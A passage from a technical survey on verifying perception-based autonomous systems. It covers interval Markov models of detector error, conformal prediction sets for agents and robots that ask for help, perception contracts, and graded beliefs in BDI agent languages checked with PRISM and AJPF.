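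The third step therefore widens each interval. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped type in the formula above, to the detection data and use its slope to estimate how much the probability varies inside each bin. The synthetic curve never changes by more than 2.5 percentage points per metre, so the probability anywhere in a ten-metre bin is within 25 points of the bin's average.

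### Verifying with intervals

An interval Markov decision process has a set of states and, in each state, one or more actions. For every state *s*, action *a* and next state *s′*, it has an interval [*l*, *u*] instead of a single transition probability. At each step, one may choose any available action and any probabilities that lie in the intervals and add up to 1. An ordinary Markov chain is the special case with one action per state and intervals of zero width.

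In the braking model, the intervals represent uncertainty about the detector. The choice of actions represents imprecision in the model of the car's motion, where one state can have several successors. PRISM searches over all these choices for the lowest and highest probability that the car meets its requirement. Suppose that, in the example with two chances to detect an obstacle, the intervals are 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.97. The lowest probability of stopping is 1 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.96, and the highest is 1 − 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.994. If the required probability is at least 0.97, the car no longer passes, because the lowest probability is below that.

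Cleaveland and colleagues prove that

P_min ≤ P_system ≤ P_max

with at least the confidence the user chose, such as 95%. P_system is the real system's probability of meeting the requirement, and the other two come from the model. The confidence describes the collection of data. If a team repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true probability.

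The theorem's two main premises are that the model of the controller and the car's motion covers everything the real controller and car can do, and that the widening covers the real variation inside each bin. In practice, the researchers explain, the second premise means that some curve of the type they fit matches the true detection probabilities. They write that this premise was "largely upheld" in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to later work.

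### A synthetic detector and YOLO11

The synthetic detector classifies each image at random with the probabilities given above, so its true error rates are known exactly. In the synthetic test, the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Cleaveland and colleagues then used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the YOLO11 network as the detector. To measure the detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 images. They then did another 500 runs with the braking system active and the same starting distance and speed as in the synthetic test. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so it stayed safe in 34% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 38%.

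The researchers compared their method with three simpler ones. The table shows when each method's range contained the safety rate observed in the runs.

| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates without intervals | Similar to unwidened intervals, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Intervals without widening | Only for very narrow bins | Only for narrow bins |
| Intervals from the logistic curve alone | Nearly the same results as the true rates | Not for narrow bins |
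| Widened intervals | For every bin width | For every bin width |

Badithela and colleagues use the measured rates without intervals. For the synthetic detector, intervals with only 70% of the widening still contained the observed rate, so this case probably needs less than the full amount.

A range must also be narrow to be useful, since a range from 0 to 1 would contain every observed rate. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges as "quite conservative" for wide bins. In CARLA, the range from the model contained the whole interval from the 500 braking runs at every bin width, so the runs gave a more precise answer than verification did. But with the model, engineers can reuse the same 181,000 images for another controller or starting speed without driving again.

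Intervals from the logistic curve alone worked almost perfectly when the true curve was logistic, but failed for some bin widths with YOLO11. Cleaveland and colleagues take this as a sign that the real detector does not follow such a curve. Read strictly, the theorem's premise about widening was therefore false in the realistic experiment. The results suggest that the widening was still large enough, but this evidence comes from one simulated obstacle, and the proof does not guarantee it.

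A later paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), also uses bounds that depend on the state. It bounds the error in estimated quantities such as position, then computes which states the system can reach.

### When detections are not fresh draws

Like the TaxiNet chain, the proof assumes that, given the true state, each detection is independent of earlier ones, although real errors can persist from one image to the next.

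The range computed for the safety probability still holds under some dependence between detections, because PRISM's search allows the detection probability to take any value in its interval at every step, whatever happened before. If the interval is 0.85 to 0.95 and a miss lowers the next detection probability from 0.92 to 0.86, the model covers this. But if a miss lowers it to 0.20, because the obstacle is a dark car at dusk, that value is outside the interval and the true safety probability can lie outside the computed range.

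Dependence also affects the intervals, because the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes that the images are independent. The 181,000 images come from only 500 approaches to the same Prius. If they are spread evenly, a five-metre bin contains about 4,300 of them, and with no misses the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.09%. But if the obstacle is either detected in all the images from an approach or missed in all of them, the bin has only 500 independent cases, and the limit is 0.74%. A cautious team would count approaches instead of images and vary the obstacle, the light and the road from one approach to the next.

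The CARLA runs are somewhat reassuring, because they included whatever dependence between errors the simulator produced, and the widened range still contained the result. However, the measured rates without intervals never produced a range that contained it, even with the narrowest bins. Persistent errors could explain this, and so could a difference between the slow runs that supplied the images and the fast runs that tested the brakes. The published comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

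### The data behind a one-in-a-million claim

A team would need about 3.7 million independent images without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a million. A single miss would raise the number to 5.6 million. If the claim has to hold in twenty bins at once, each bin would need 6.7 million images, for a total of 134 million.

A team might reply that the car has to be this reliable but the detector doesn't. Suppose the car crashes only if the detector misses the obstacle in three images in a row. If each miss has a probability of 1% and the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01³, or one in a million. To show that the miss rate in one bin is below 1%, the team needs only 368 images without a miss, about a ten-thousandth of the data.

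Nearly all of that saving comes from assuming that misses are independent. If one miss in ten has a cause that lasts for all three images, the probability of three misses is at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, yet the results on the 368 images would be the same. Without the assumption, the team would have to test about 3.7 million whole approaches without a crash. At five seconds each, that is seven months of simulated driving, which many computers working in parallel could finish in days. The result would apply only to the obstacles, weather and camera faults included in the simulator.

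## Prediction sets used as beliefs with a stated error rate

The braking analysis measures how often an existing detector errs. With conformal prediction, the engineer chooses the error rate first, say 10%. The classifier may then return several labels for a doubtful image, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, and on average at most 10% of its sets omit the right label. A set gives the agent less specific information than a single label, but the engineer has chosen how often the resulting belief may be false.

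### From scores to sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and labelled examples that it did not train on. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also describes a full version that sets no data aside but has to refit the model many times. The split version has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on each held-out example and record 1 minus the score of the correct label. A high number means that the classifier did badly.
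2. Sort these numbers. With *N* examples and an error rate of ε, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new image, keep every label for which 1 minus the score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest number is 0.85, so a label needs a score of at least 0.15 to be in the set. An image with scores of 0.48 for "pedestrian", 0.37 for "cyclist", 0.10 for "vehicle" and 0.05 for "clear" gives the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. An image with a score of 0.97 for "clear" gives {clear}.

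The guarantee is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee comes from ranking the new image's number for its correct label among the 99 recorded ones. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, where the correct label passes. This holds whatever the classifier's accuracy or calibration, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on how the new example relates to the held-out ones, not on whether the model is correct.

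Lower error rates need more examples. With 99 examples and a rate of 0.5%, the formula gives the 100th smallest of 99 numbers, which does not exist, so every set has to contain every label. A rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples.

### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over possible collections of held-out examples as well as over new images. If 100 teams each collected their own 99 examples, about six would get a cut-off with true coverage below 85%.

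Averaging over images is more dangerous. If 2 images in 100 show a pedestrian, the sets could omit "pedestrian" from both and still reach 95% coverage, as long as they contained the right label for 97% of the other images.

An engineer can instead calibrate each class separately, using only held-out images of that class. For pedestrians, the guarantee becomes

P("pedestrian" is in the set | there is a pedestrian) ≥ 1 − ε

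which limits the miss rate. But *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that cut-offs for classes with few examples are noisy and often make the sets too large. With 12 images of wheelchair users and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives the 13th smallest of 12 numbers, so "wheelchair user" goes into every set.

*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes a compromise that guarantees the unweighted average of the classes' coverage rates. This helps rare classes, but it is too weak for a safety argument about one of them. With four classes, an average of 95% allows 80% coverage for pedestrians if the other three classes have 100%.

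Even a coverage guarantee for pedestrians is an average over pedestrians, so coverage may be much lower for those in dark clothing. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data.

### What an agent believes when it receives a set

An agent that receives the prediction set {pedestrian, cyclist} should believe "pedestrian or cyclist" without believing either one. It can still move over to leave more room, because that suits both. In general, the agent may use a plan only if the plan's guard would hold for every member of the set.

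Gwendolen's beliefs are simple statements, so the abstraction engine has to encode the set. One could add *possible(X)* for each label in the set and let the car continue if ~B possible(pedestrian). As with *pedestrian_ahead*, negation by failure makes this unsafe if the detector crashes. The guard also succeeds for an empty set, which can occur if no label passes the cut-off. It is safer for the engine to add *ruled_out(X)* for each label outside the set, and to rule out nothing if the set is empty:

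```
+!drive : { B ruled_out(pedestrian), B ruled_out(cyclist),
            B ruled_out(vehicle) }   ←  perf(continue)
+!drive : { True }                   ←  perf(brake)
```

The agent uses the first plan that applies, so it brakes unless the engine has ruled out all three hazards. AJPF could verify

□(A continue → B ruled_out(pedestrian))

Suppose the engineer has calibrated the pedestrian class separately, with an error rate of 2%, and the engine renews the beliefs with every image. When there is a pedestrian, the engine rules one out at most 2% of the time. The proof shows that the agent never continues unless it believes there is no pedestrian. Together, the error rate and the proof imply that the car continues in at most 2% of the decisions it makes with a pedestrian ahead.

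With a single cut-off for all classes, the argument fails, because the sets could omit every pedestrian if pedestrians are rare.

A lenient cut-off produces large sets, and if most of them contain "pedestrian", the agent brakes most of the time, even though the proof and the guarantee still hold. The number of labels is a poor measure of this problem, however. The car should brake whichever label in {pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle} is correct, whereas the smaller set {vehicle, clear} may make it brake for a shadow.

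### A robot that asks for help

When its prediction set is too large, a robot can also ask a person nearby for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to a robot whose plans come from a language model. The system, KnowNo, builds its sets from actions instead of labels. If somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the model proposes several actions. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. If the prediction set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

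The team calibrated each task on 400 examples and used a slightly stricter error rate so that the coverage would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target was a correct plan in 75% of trials. The robot planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it planned correctly in 41% of trials.

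In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a plan. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last options on the list regardless of their content. KnowNo still reached the target with this model, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

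The guarantee assumes the text description of the scene is correct, which is the correct-sensor assumption again. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the model may list only one possible action, and the robot won't ask for help. The guarantee also assumes the person answers correctly, but the remote agent in Austin did not.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to choose among six actions in a grid world. Before training, a target of 95% put all six actions in every set, so the robot asked at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps. The researchers then added a penalty to the training for sets that contain a wrong action alongside the right one, which reduced it to 9.7%. Here is what different targets cost with the final model:

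| Target coverage | Steps at which the robot asks | Missions completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Because a mission has many steps, asking at fewer than one step in ten interrupts half of all missions.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses prediction sets for a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions. Its calibration penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so the robot asks about all plausible choices instead of guessing what the user meant. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists further successors, including one that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks.

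### Fifty decisions in a row

A car approaching a crossing can't stop to ask for help. Suppose it makes fifty decisions on the way, each using a prediction set with 98% coverage. The union bound on the chance that at least one set omits the truth is 50 × 2% = 100%, so it gives no assurance. If the errors are independent, all fifty sets contain the truth with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Guaranteeing 95% coverage over the whole approach by the union bound would require 99.9% coverage for each decision. With 999 held-out examples, the cut-off would then be the largest recorded number. A single mislabelled image could set the cut-off so high that nearly every label is included in the prediction set.

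The ranking argument also fails for a sequence of decisions, because it requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that the held-out examples and the new one are equally probable in any order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but successive images from a moving robot aren't, because each resembles the last and, as Ren and colleagues point out, the robot's actions influence what it observes next.

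KnowNo treats a whole mission as one example and records one number for it, which is 1 minus the lowest score given to a correct action at any step. If the correct actions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the mission's number is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With 400 missions and an error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 381st smallest of these numbers, and the robot applies it at every step. A new mission from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that all its prediction sets contain the correct action. This holds however the steps within a mission depend on one another, as long as the missions are exchangeable.

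The calibration missions record only what happens after correct actions. This works because a person resolves every doubtful choice, so the robot stays on the correct course as long as each set contains the right action. Once a set omits it, the mission already counts as a failure. A car that brakes on an empty road because its prediction set is {pedestrian, clear} has no person to resolve the doubt. It acts differently from a correctly informed driver, and its next images then come from situations that the calibration data may not include.

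### Error bounds that depend on where the system is

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* deals with this by recording complete runs under the controller being verified. The perception network estimates a quantity such as position, so the prediction set is an interval around the estimate.

One interval width for the whole run would have to allow for the worst place. A small racing car's laser-based estimates, for instance, are much less accurate near a corner than in the straight hallway. The researchers therefore divide the state space into box-shaped regions with separate error bounds:

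1. For each recorded run, they take the largest perception error that occurred inside the region.
2. They sort these errors and take a quantile as the region's bound. If seven regions share a total error rate of 5% equally, each may fail 0.71% of the time. With 1,500 runs through a region, the bound is then the tenth-largest error.
3. By the union bound over the regions, a new run stays within all the bounds from start to finish with probability at least 95%.

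A genetic algorithm chooses how to divide the space into regions. It starts with 1,000 random partitions, keeps the better half, combines and alters them, and repeats this for 100 generations. It favours narrow bounds in regions the system visits often, and early in a run, because early errors have longer to grow. It can also divide the 5% unequally among the regions. The team used one group of runs to choose the regions and another to compute the bounds, because using the same runs for both could make the bounds too narrow.

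Verisig, the verification tool used for the underwater vehicle, then replaces the camera and network with the true value plus any error up to the region's bound, and computes every state the system could reach. If none of these states is unsafe, a real run is safe with probability at least 95%. The calculation has to branch whenever the possible states straddle two regions, so the researchers merge similar branches, which saves time but enlarges the computed set of reachable states.

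They compared their method, whose bounds vary by region, with bounds that vary over time, on mountain car and on a simulated racing car. Smaller computed sets make it easier to prove that the system avoids danger.

| | Bounds by region | Best bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: total size of the computed sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: area of the computed sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
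| Racing car: verified distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The sets for mountain car shrank by 21%, but computing them took five times as long. The sets for the racing car shrank by only half a percent, but the regional bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, compared with 94.6% for the time-based bounds. With just two regions, the mountain car result was much worse than the time-based one, so the division into regions has to be fine enough to isolate the difficult places.

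An agent that used such bounds while driving would know only its estimate, not which region it is in, so it could not safely choose a bound from the estimate alone. Suppose the error is at most 0.5 metres when a crossing is 10 metres away or more, and at most 2 metres when it is closer, and the estimate is 10.4 metres. If the abstraction engine applied the bound for 10.4 metres, it would conclude that the distance is between 9.9 and 10.9 metres. But a true distance of 8.4 metres could also produce this estimate, so the correct interval runs from 8.4 to 10.9 metres. An agent with the shorter interval could falsely believe that it is at least 9 metres away.

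### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies the allowed estimates for each true state. It must satisfy what Mitra and colleagues call conformance, meaning that the real network's estimates are always among the allowed ones, and correctness, meaning that the system is provably safe with any allowed estimate.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built such contracts for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They centred each allowed set on a fit to the network's actual estimates, then made the set as large as it could be while keeping the system safe. The safety proof therefore succeeds by construction, and they measured how often the network's estimates fell inside the sets. Under some conditions more than 90% did, but in parts of the state space the match was poor.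 With conformal bounds, by contrast, the engineer fixes the error rate and the safety proof may fail.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Its algorithm first fits the contract to a chosen share of the network's estimates. If the safety proof then fails, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, fits a new contract and tries the proof again. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded with a contract that contained 92.4% of the estimates. The removed conditions included some of ordinary brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings. Of 10 simulated landings under removed conditions, 8 violated the safety requirement.

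The paper gives a formula for how far the true share could lie below the measured one. The formula requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but the printed algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With 40,000 samples, the effect is probably small. Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by keeping some examples out of the fitting.

The remaining 7.6% is more serious, because the proof assumes that every estimate is within the contract. In 30 test landings under the permitted conditions, the share within it was higher, at 98.6%, but each landing involved about 1,000 estimates. If the errors were independent, the chance that every estimate in a landing was within the contract would be less than one in a million. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the range of states that the proof had computed, probably because the controller usually has time to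 correct for a single bad estimate. Since the theorem's premise almost never holds for an entire landing, the evidence that the aircraft lands safely comes mostly from the test landings.

A running system can't check its own contract, because it has no access to the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert the contract by computing, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it, as in the crossing example. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. This is the numerical counterpart of requiring a guard to hold for every member of a set. They tested the method on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to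 learned sets that didn't always contain the true state.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees apply only to new cases that resemble the calibration data. If a team calibrates its detector to 95% coverage by day, and a fifth of the driving is at night, the guarantee for all driving is only 0.8 × 95% = 76%, because the detector could always be wrong at night. Calibrating on whole runs doesn't help, since night-time runs are not exchangeable with daytime ones either.

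Unlike the calibration data, the network's training data don't have to match the conditions in which it runs. The mountain car network had trained on sharp images and ran on blurred ones, but its bounds held in about 95% of test runs because the team had calibrated them on blurred images too.

Coverage can stay on target when the test conditions change, even though nothing guarantees it. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner on grids with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Coverage fell from 98.7% to 98.1% with their training method and to 95.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, so both still met the 95% target. However, there were only 80 new grids, and they were smaller, which may have made the missions easier.

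Changing the agent, like changing the weather, can make the old calibration runs unrepresentative. For example, if a programmer adds a plan that makes the car slow down earlier, the car will see more pedestrians from a distance. The team can simply run AJPF again on the new code, but it also has to collect new runs. If the agent acts on prediction sets, adjusting the cut-off also changes how the car drives and therefore which images it sees. The team can avoid having to readjust the cut-off after each set of runs by fixing it and then measuring the coverage on fresh runs.

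Adaptive methods adjust the cut-off during operation. In a simple version with a target error rate of 2%, the system updates the rate *r* that it uses for the next set:

r ← r + 0.01 × (0.02 − m)

where *m* is 1 if the last set omitted the truth and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers *r* by 0.0098, which makes the next set larger, and each correct set raises it by 0.0002. Once *r* reaches zero, the set contains every label and cannot be wrong. Starting from 0.02, there can be at most three misses in fifty decisions, however much conditions change and however the agent's actions affect what it sees. But if the three misses come first, every remaining set contains every label, and an agent that acts only when its guard holds for all of them will stand still.

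The update also requires the system to receive the correct answer after each decision. A robot arm can soon sense whether it is holding an object, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and passes her safely gets no correction. The car would record the miss as a success and make its next prediction sets slightly smaller.

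## Agents that hold beliefs by degree

A prediction set gives an agent the answers that remain possible, but no number for how likely each one is. The abstraction engine could instead pass the probability to the agent, whose plans could then test its value. Researchers have designed several BDI languages with graded beliefs, partly because ordinary BDI languages perform badly when perception is noisy.

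Coelho and Nogueira (2014), in *Probabilistic Selection in AGENTSPEAK(L)*, demonstrated the problem in AgentSpeak, a BDI language whose plans resemble Gwendolen's. They used a game in which two teams of agents search a grid for gold and carry it to a depot. One team barely uses the language's BDI features, and the other won the 2006 Multi-Agent Programming Contest playing this game. They made a chosen share of perceptions and actions go wrong, ran ten samples at each noise level, and counted the gold. Noise of 5% clearly reduced both teams' scores.

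Each agent treats a misreading as a fact, and in the winning team a misreading can also affect other agents. A miner that sees gold but has no room for it broadcasts the location, the others bid to collect it, and a leader chooses one of them. If there was no gold, the chosen miner makes a wasted journey. Because the noise affected actions as well as perception, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from false beliefs.

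Coelho and Nogueira propose to keep the agent's beliefs as they are and change how it chooses which intention to pursue next. They avoided changing the beliefs because guards work by matching statements in a list, and a probability distribution is not such a list. The standard AgentSpeak interpreter, Jason, works through the intentions in turn. Coelho and Nogueira would instead calculate which action should bring in the most gold on average, but they had not yet built this. It could help an agent choose among its plans, although a false belief would still satisfy the guard of a wrong plan.

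### What a degree can mean

The pedestrian detector used a single threshold of 0.01 for both ordinary driving and passing a stopped school bus, although passing the bus needed a threshold of 0.001. Keeping the score as a number would solve this problem, because an agent that receives the score of 0.009 can apply a different threshold in each plan.

In *Graded BDI Models for Agent Architectures* (Casali, Godo and Sierra, 2005), the degree of a belief is its probability. If φ is an ordinary true-or-false statement, then Bφ is a statement that can be partly true, with a truth value equal to the probability of φ. The paper uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which an if-then statement has the truth value min(1, 1 − x + y), where x is the truth value of the "if" part and y is the truth value of the "then" part. So "if 0.9 then Bφ" is completely true exactly when the probability of φ is at least 0.9. This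 formula is abbreviated to (Bφ, 0.9).

Their agent keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate logical systems connected by "bridge rules". An engineer could write a rule that sends for the lifting robot if the belief system proves (B human_here, 0.95) and the intention system contains a rescue. Desires and intentions have degrees too, and an intention's degree reflects the benefit of reaching the goal against its cost. The belief axioms make the degrees obey the laws of probability at any one moment. They don't specify how a new sensor reading changes a degree, so the designer must add a rule for that.

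A Bayesian network provides such a rule. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. Coelho and Nogueira cite five attempts to combine these networks with BDI agents, including AgentSpeak(PL), a language with a network built in. The degree of belief in a statement is then its probability given all the evidence so far, and the natural guard compares that probability with a threshold.

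The rescue robot shows what this adds. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that a human is somewhere in its nine squares, with 10% for each square, and its sensor has the same error rates as before, a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. If the sensor reports a human in the first square, the probability that one is there becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84

A second, independent report raises the robot's degree of belief to 0.996. If a guard required 0.95, the robot would take this second reading before calling the lifting robot.

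The difference is larger when the sensor reports nothing. After one reading in each square without a report, the Gwendolen robot believes the area is empty and leaves, although the probability that somebody is there has fallen only from 90% to 31%. A robot that tracked this probability could search again, and a second sweep without a report would lower it to 2.3%, if the human doesn't move and the sensor's errors are independent.

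Degrees of belief can be rankings instead of probabilities. CAN is a small BDI language that researchers use mainly to define exactly how such agents execute. *CAN(PLAN)+* (Bauters, Liu and colleagues, 2014) extends it to uncertain beliefs and actions, and lets the agent plan ahead under uncertainty. An agent can keep its beliefs in several stores that represent uncertainty in different ways, and the language places the beliefs on a common ranking so that they can be compared. When new evidence arrives, the agent revises a store of probabilities by Bayes' rule and a store of rankings by reordering it. A guard can then test whether one statement is more plausible than another. Rankings are useful when nobody has measured error rates, but they can't support a claim that a belief is false at most 2% of the time.

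Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025) name machine learning as one source of uncertain beliefs. They also point out that a message from another agent may strengthen or weaken a belief without cancelling it, a change that an agent with yes-or-no beliefs cannot represent. Sevegnani and Xu belong to a group that has verified CAN agents by translating them into bigraphs, diagrams of nested and linked parts that change according to fixed rules.

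### Ten beliefs at 0.95

Most guards have several conditions. Suppose a car may move off after a collision only if it holds each of ten beliefs to a degree of at least 0.9, including that nobody is underneath it and that the next lane is free. If every degree is 0.95, the guard succeeds, but the probability that all ten beliefs are true depends on how often their errors coincide.

| How the errors coincide | Probability that all ten are true | Degree each belief needs for 0.9 overall |
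|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Independently | 0.60 | 0.9895 |
| Always all together | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the worst case, the car moves off with an even chance that one of its ten beliefs is false.

Casali and colleagues use a logic with two kinds of "and", which give the two extremes. One adds the degrees and subtracts 1 for each "and", which gives 0.50 here. The other takes the smallest degree, 0.95. A cautious programmer who doesn't know how the errors are related should use the first. The programmer could instead use the degree of the whole conjunction, B(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₁₀), but calculating it requires a model of how the ten statements depend on one another.

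*Probabilistic Agent Programs* (Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian, 2008) describes a language in which the programmer must state, for each rule, a range for the probability of its condition and how to combine the probabilities of the condition's parts. The programmer can treat the parts as independent, treat them as overlapping as much or as little as possible, or make no assumption. In the paper's example, an agent sends a warning if the probability that an image shows an enemy vehicle with a certain type of gun turret is at least 0.7. The rule makes no assumption about how the two identifications are related. If the vehicle and the turret each have a probability of 0.8, the probability of both lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent sends no warning because it could be below 0.7. If the rule assumed maximum overlap, the probability of both would be 0.8 and the agent would send the warning.

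Dix and colleagues' basic version still requires an action's own precondition to hold with a probability of 100% before an agent may take the action. If that precondition depends on a classifier that never gives a score of exactly 1, the agent can never take that action. Dix and colleagues also define a version without this requirement, but it takes much more computation.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the underlying difficulty, now known as the lottery paradox, in 1961. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every statement with a probability above 99% will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. If they combine these statements, they must accept that no ticket will win, although they know that one will. Kyburg answered that it can be reasonable to accept each statement without accepting their conjunction.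 This does not work for a Gwendolen guard, because a guard with ten conditions succeeds whenever each condition does.

The rescue robot can run into the same paradox. Suppose it is certain that a human is in one of the nine squares. Before the search, each square has a probability of 8/9 (0.89) of being empty. If the abstraction engine adds the belief *empty(X)* at a threshold of 0.85, it adds all nine beliefs. The robot deduces that the area is empty and leaves without searching. AJPF's verified property about leaving still holds in this run. A stricter threshold fails the same way on a larger grid, because each square in a ten-by-ten grid has a probability of 0.99 of being empty.

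A system that ranks its beliefs avoids the paradox. In possibility theory, which the logic of Casali and colleagues can also express, a conjunction is as certain as its least certain part, so ten beliefs at 0.95 give 0.95. This is consistent because such degrees are not frequencies. For the same reason, the car's designer cannot use them to tell how often one of the ten beliefs will be false.

### Probabilities in the model instead of the agent

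An engineer can also keep the agent's beliefs as yes or no and put the probabilities into the model the checker explores. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) does this for agents written in a simplified language related to AgentSpeak. A translator turns the agent program into a model for PRISM, with one variable for each belief and one for each plan. Each plan's variable records the step the plan has reached.

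Their example is an unmanned boat that searches for mines. One of its beliefs is declared like this:

```
Sea state is too high. {[],[0.5,10,0]}
```

The empty brackets mean that the belief doesn't depend on any other. The numbers give its probability and the mean and variance of the number of reasoning cycles before it changes. In the PRISM model, the belief becomes the variable *sea_state_is_too_high*, which is 0 or 1. The boat has a plan for revisiting areas it has missed. PRISM can start this plan only if the variables for "block explored" and "areas left unexplored" are both 1 and *sea_state_is_too_high* is 0. It then changes the plan's own variable from 0 to 1 to show that the plan has reached its first step.

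In each reasoning cycle, PRISM first updates the beliefs, then moves the plans forward. When *sea_state_is_too_high* changes to 1, the plan for missed areas can no longer start, and another plan stops the boat and waits for instructions. The human operators tell it to continue with probability 0.6 and to abort with probability 0.4.

The team built two versions of the agent and computed the lowest probability that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps. In the first version, each event triggers at most one plan, so the model is a Markov chain. It has 157,072 states, and the probability is 0.6389. In the second version, the agent sometimes has a choice of plans. That model has 270,268 states, and the lowest probability is 0.6357. Both models took about 38 seconds to build and two seconds to check. Once PRISM has built the model, the boat could also query it during a mission to find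 the plan most likely to succeed.

The model has a variable for the belief that the sea is too rough, but none for the actual state of the sea, so PRISM cannot distinguish a boat that stops for real waves from one that stops because of a faulty sensor. The notation allows one belief's probability to depend on others, so an engineer could add the real sea state as an extra variable that no plan tests and make the belief depend on it.

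In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster separate the fact from the belief. They start from the agent's Gwendolen code and a Java environment whose random choices have stated probabilities. AJPF labels each branch of its search with the probability of that choice, then exports the result as a Markov chain for PRISM.

They tried this on an unmanned aircraft that should evade other aircraft, with a radar that detects a possible collision 90% of the time. The agent has three plans, one of which evades when the agent believes there will be a collision. With AJPF alone, they could check only

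B collision → ◇A evade

which says that if the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades. In PRISM, they asked for

P=? [□(collision_ahead → ◇A evade)]

where *collision_ahead* is true whenever the simulated environment contains a possible collision, whether or not the agent believes it. The answer was 0.9. This is just the radar's reliability, because the agent always evades when it receives the belief, and the researchers used the result to confirm that the translation works. A larger version, with 22 plans divided between the aircraft and air traffic control, gave the same figure. The biggest model in the series had only 408 states, and AJPF took 19 seconds to generate it.

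AJPF still has this export. An exercise in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) concerns a robot that searches a small grid where a building may collapse on somebody. PRISM calculates an 88% chance that the robot helps any injured person, using a model with 3,546 states that takes several minutes to generate. The failures occur because the robot stops searching when it reaches the far corner and a person may walk into the building after the robot has checked it, not because of errors in perception.

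The manual also describes two ways the probabilities can be wrong. If two random choices lead to the same next state, AJPF records the probability of only one of them, although PRISM then warns that the total is not 1. When a system has several agents, the export by default gives each an equal chance of acting next, and this produces no warning. The exported model therefore gives each order in which the agents can act a probability that nobody has measured, whereas an ordinary AJPF proof covers every order that the scheduler allows.

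Translators also exist for other agent languages. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes one that turns GOAL programs into models for PRISM or Storm, a similar tool.

### A robot that is certain and wrong

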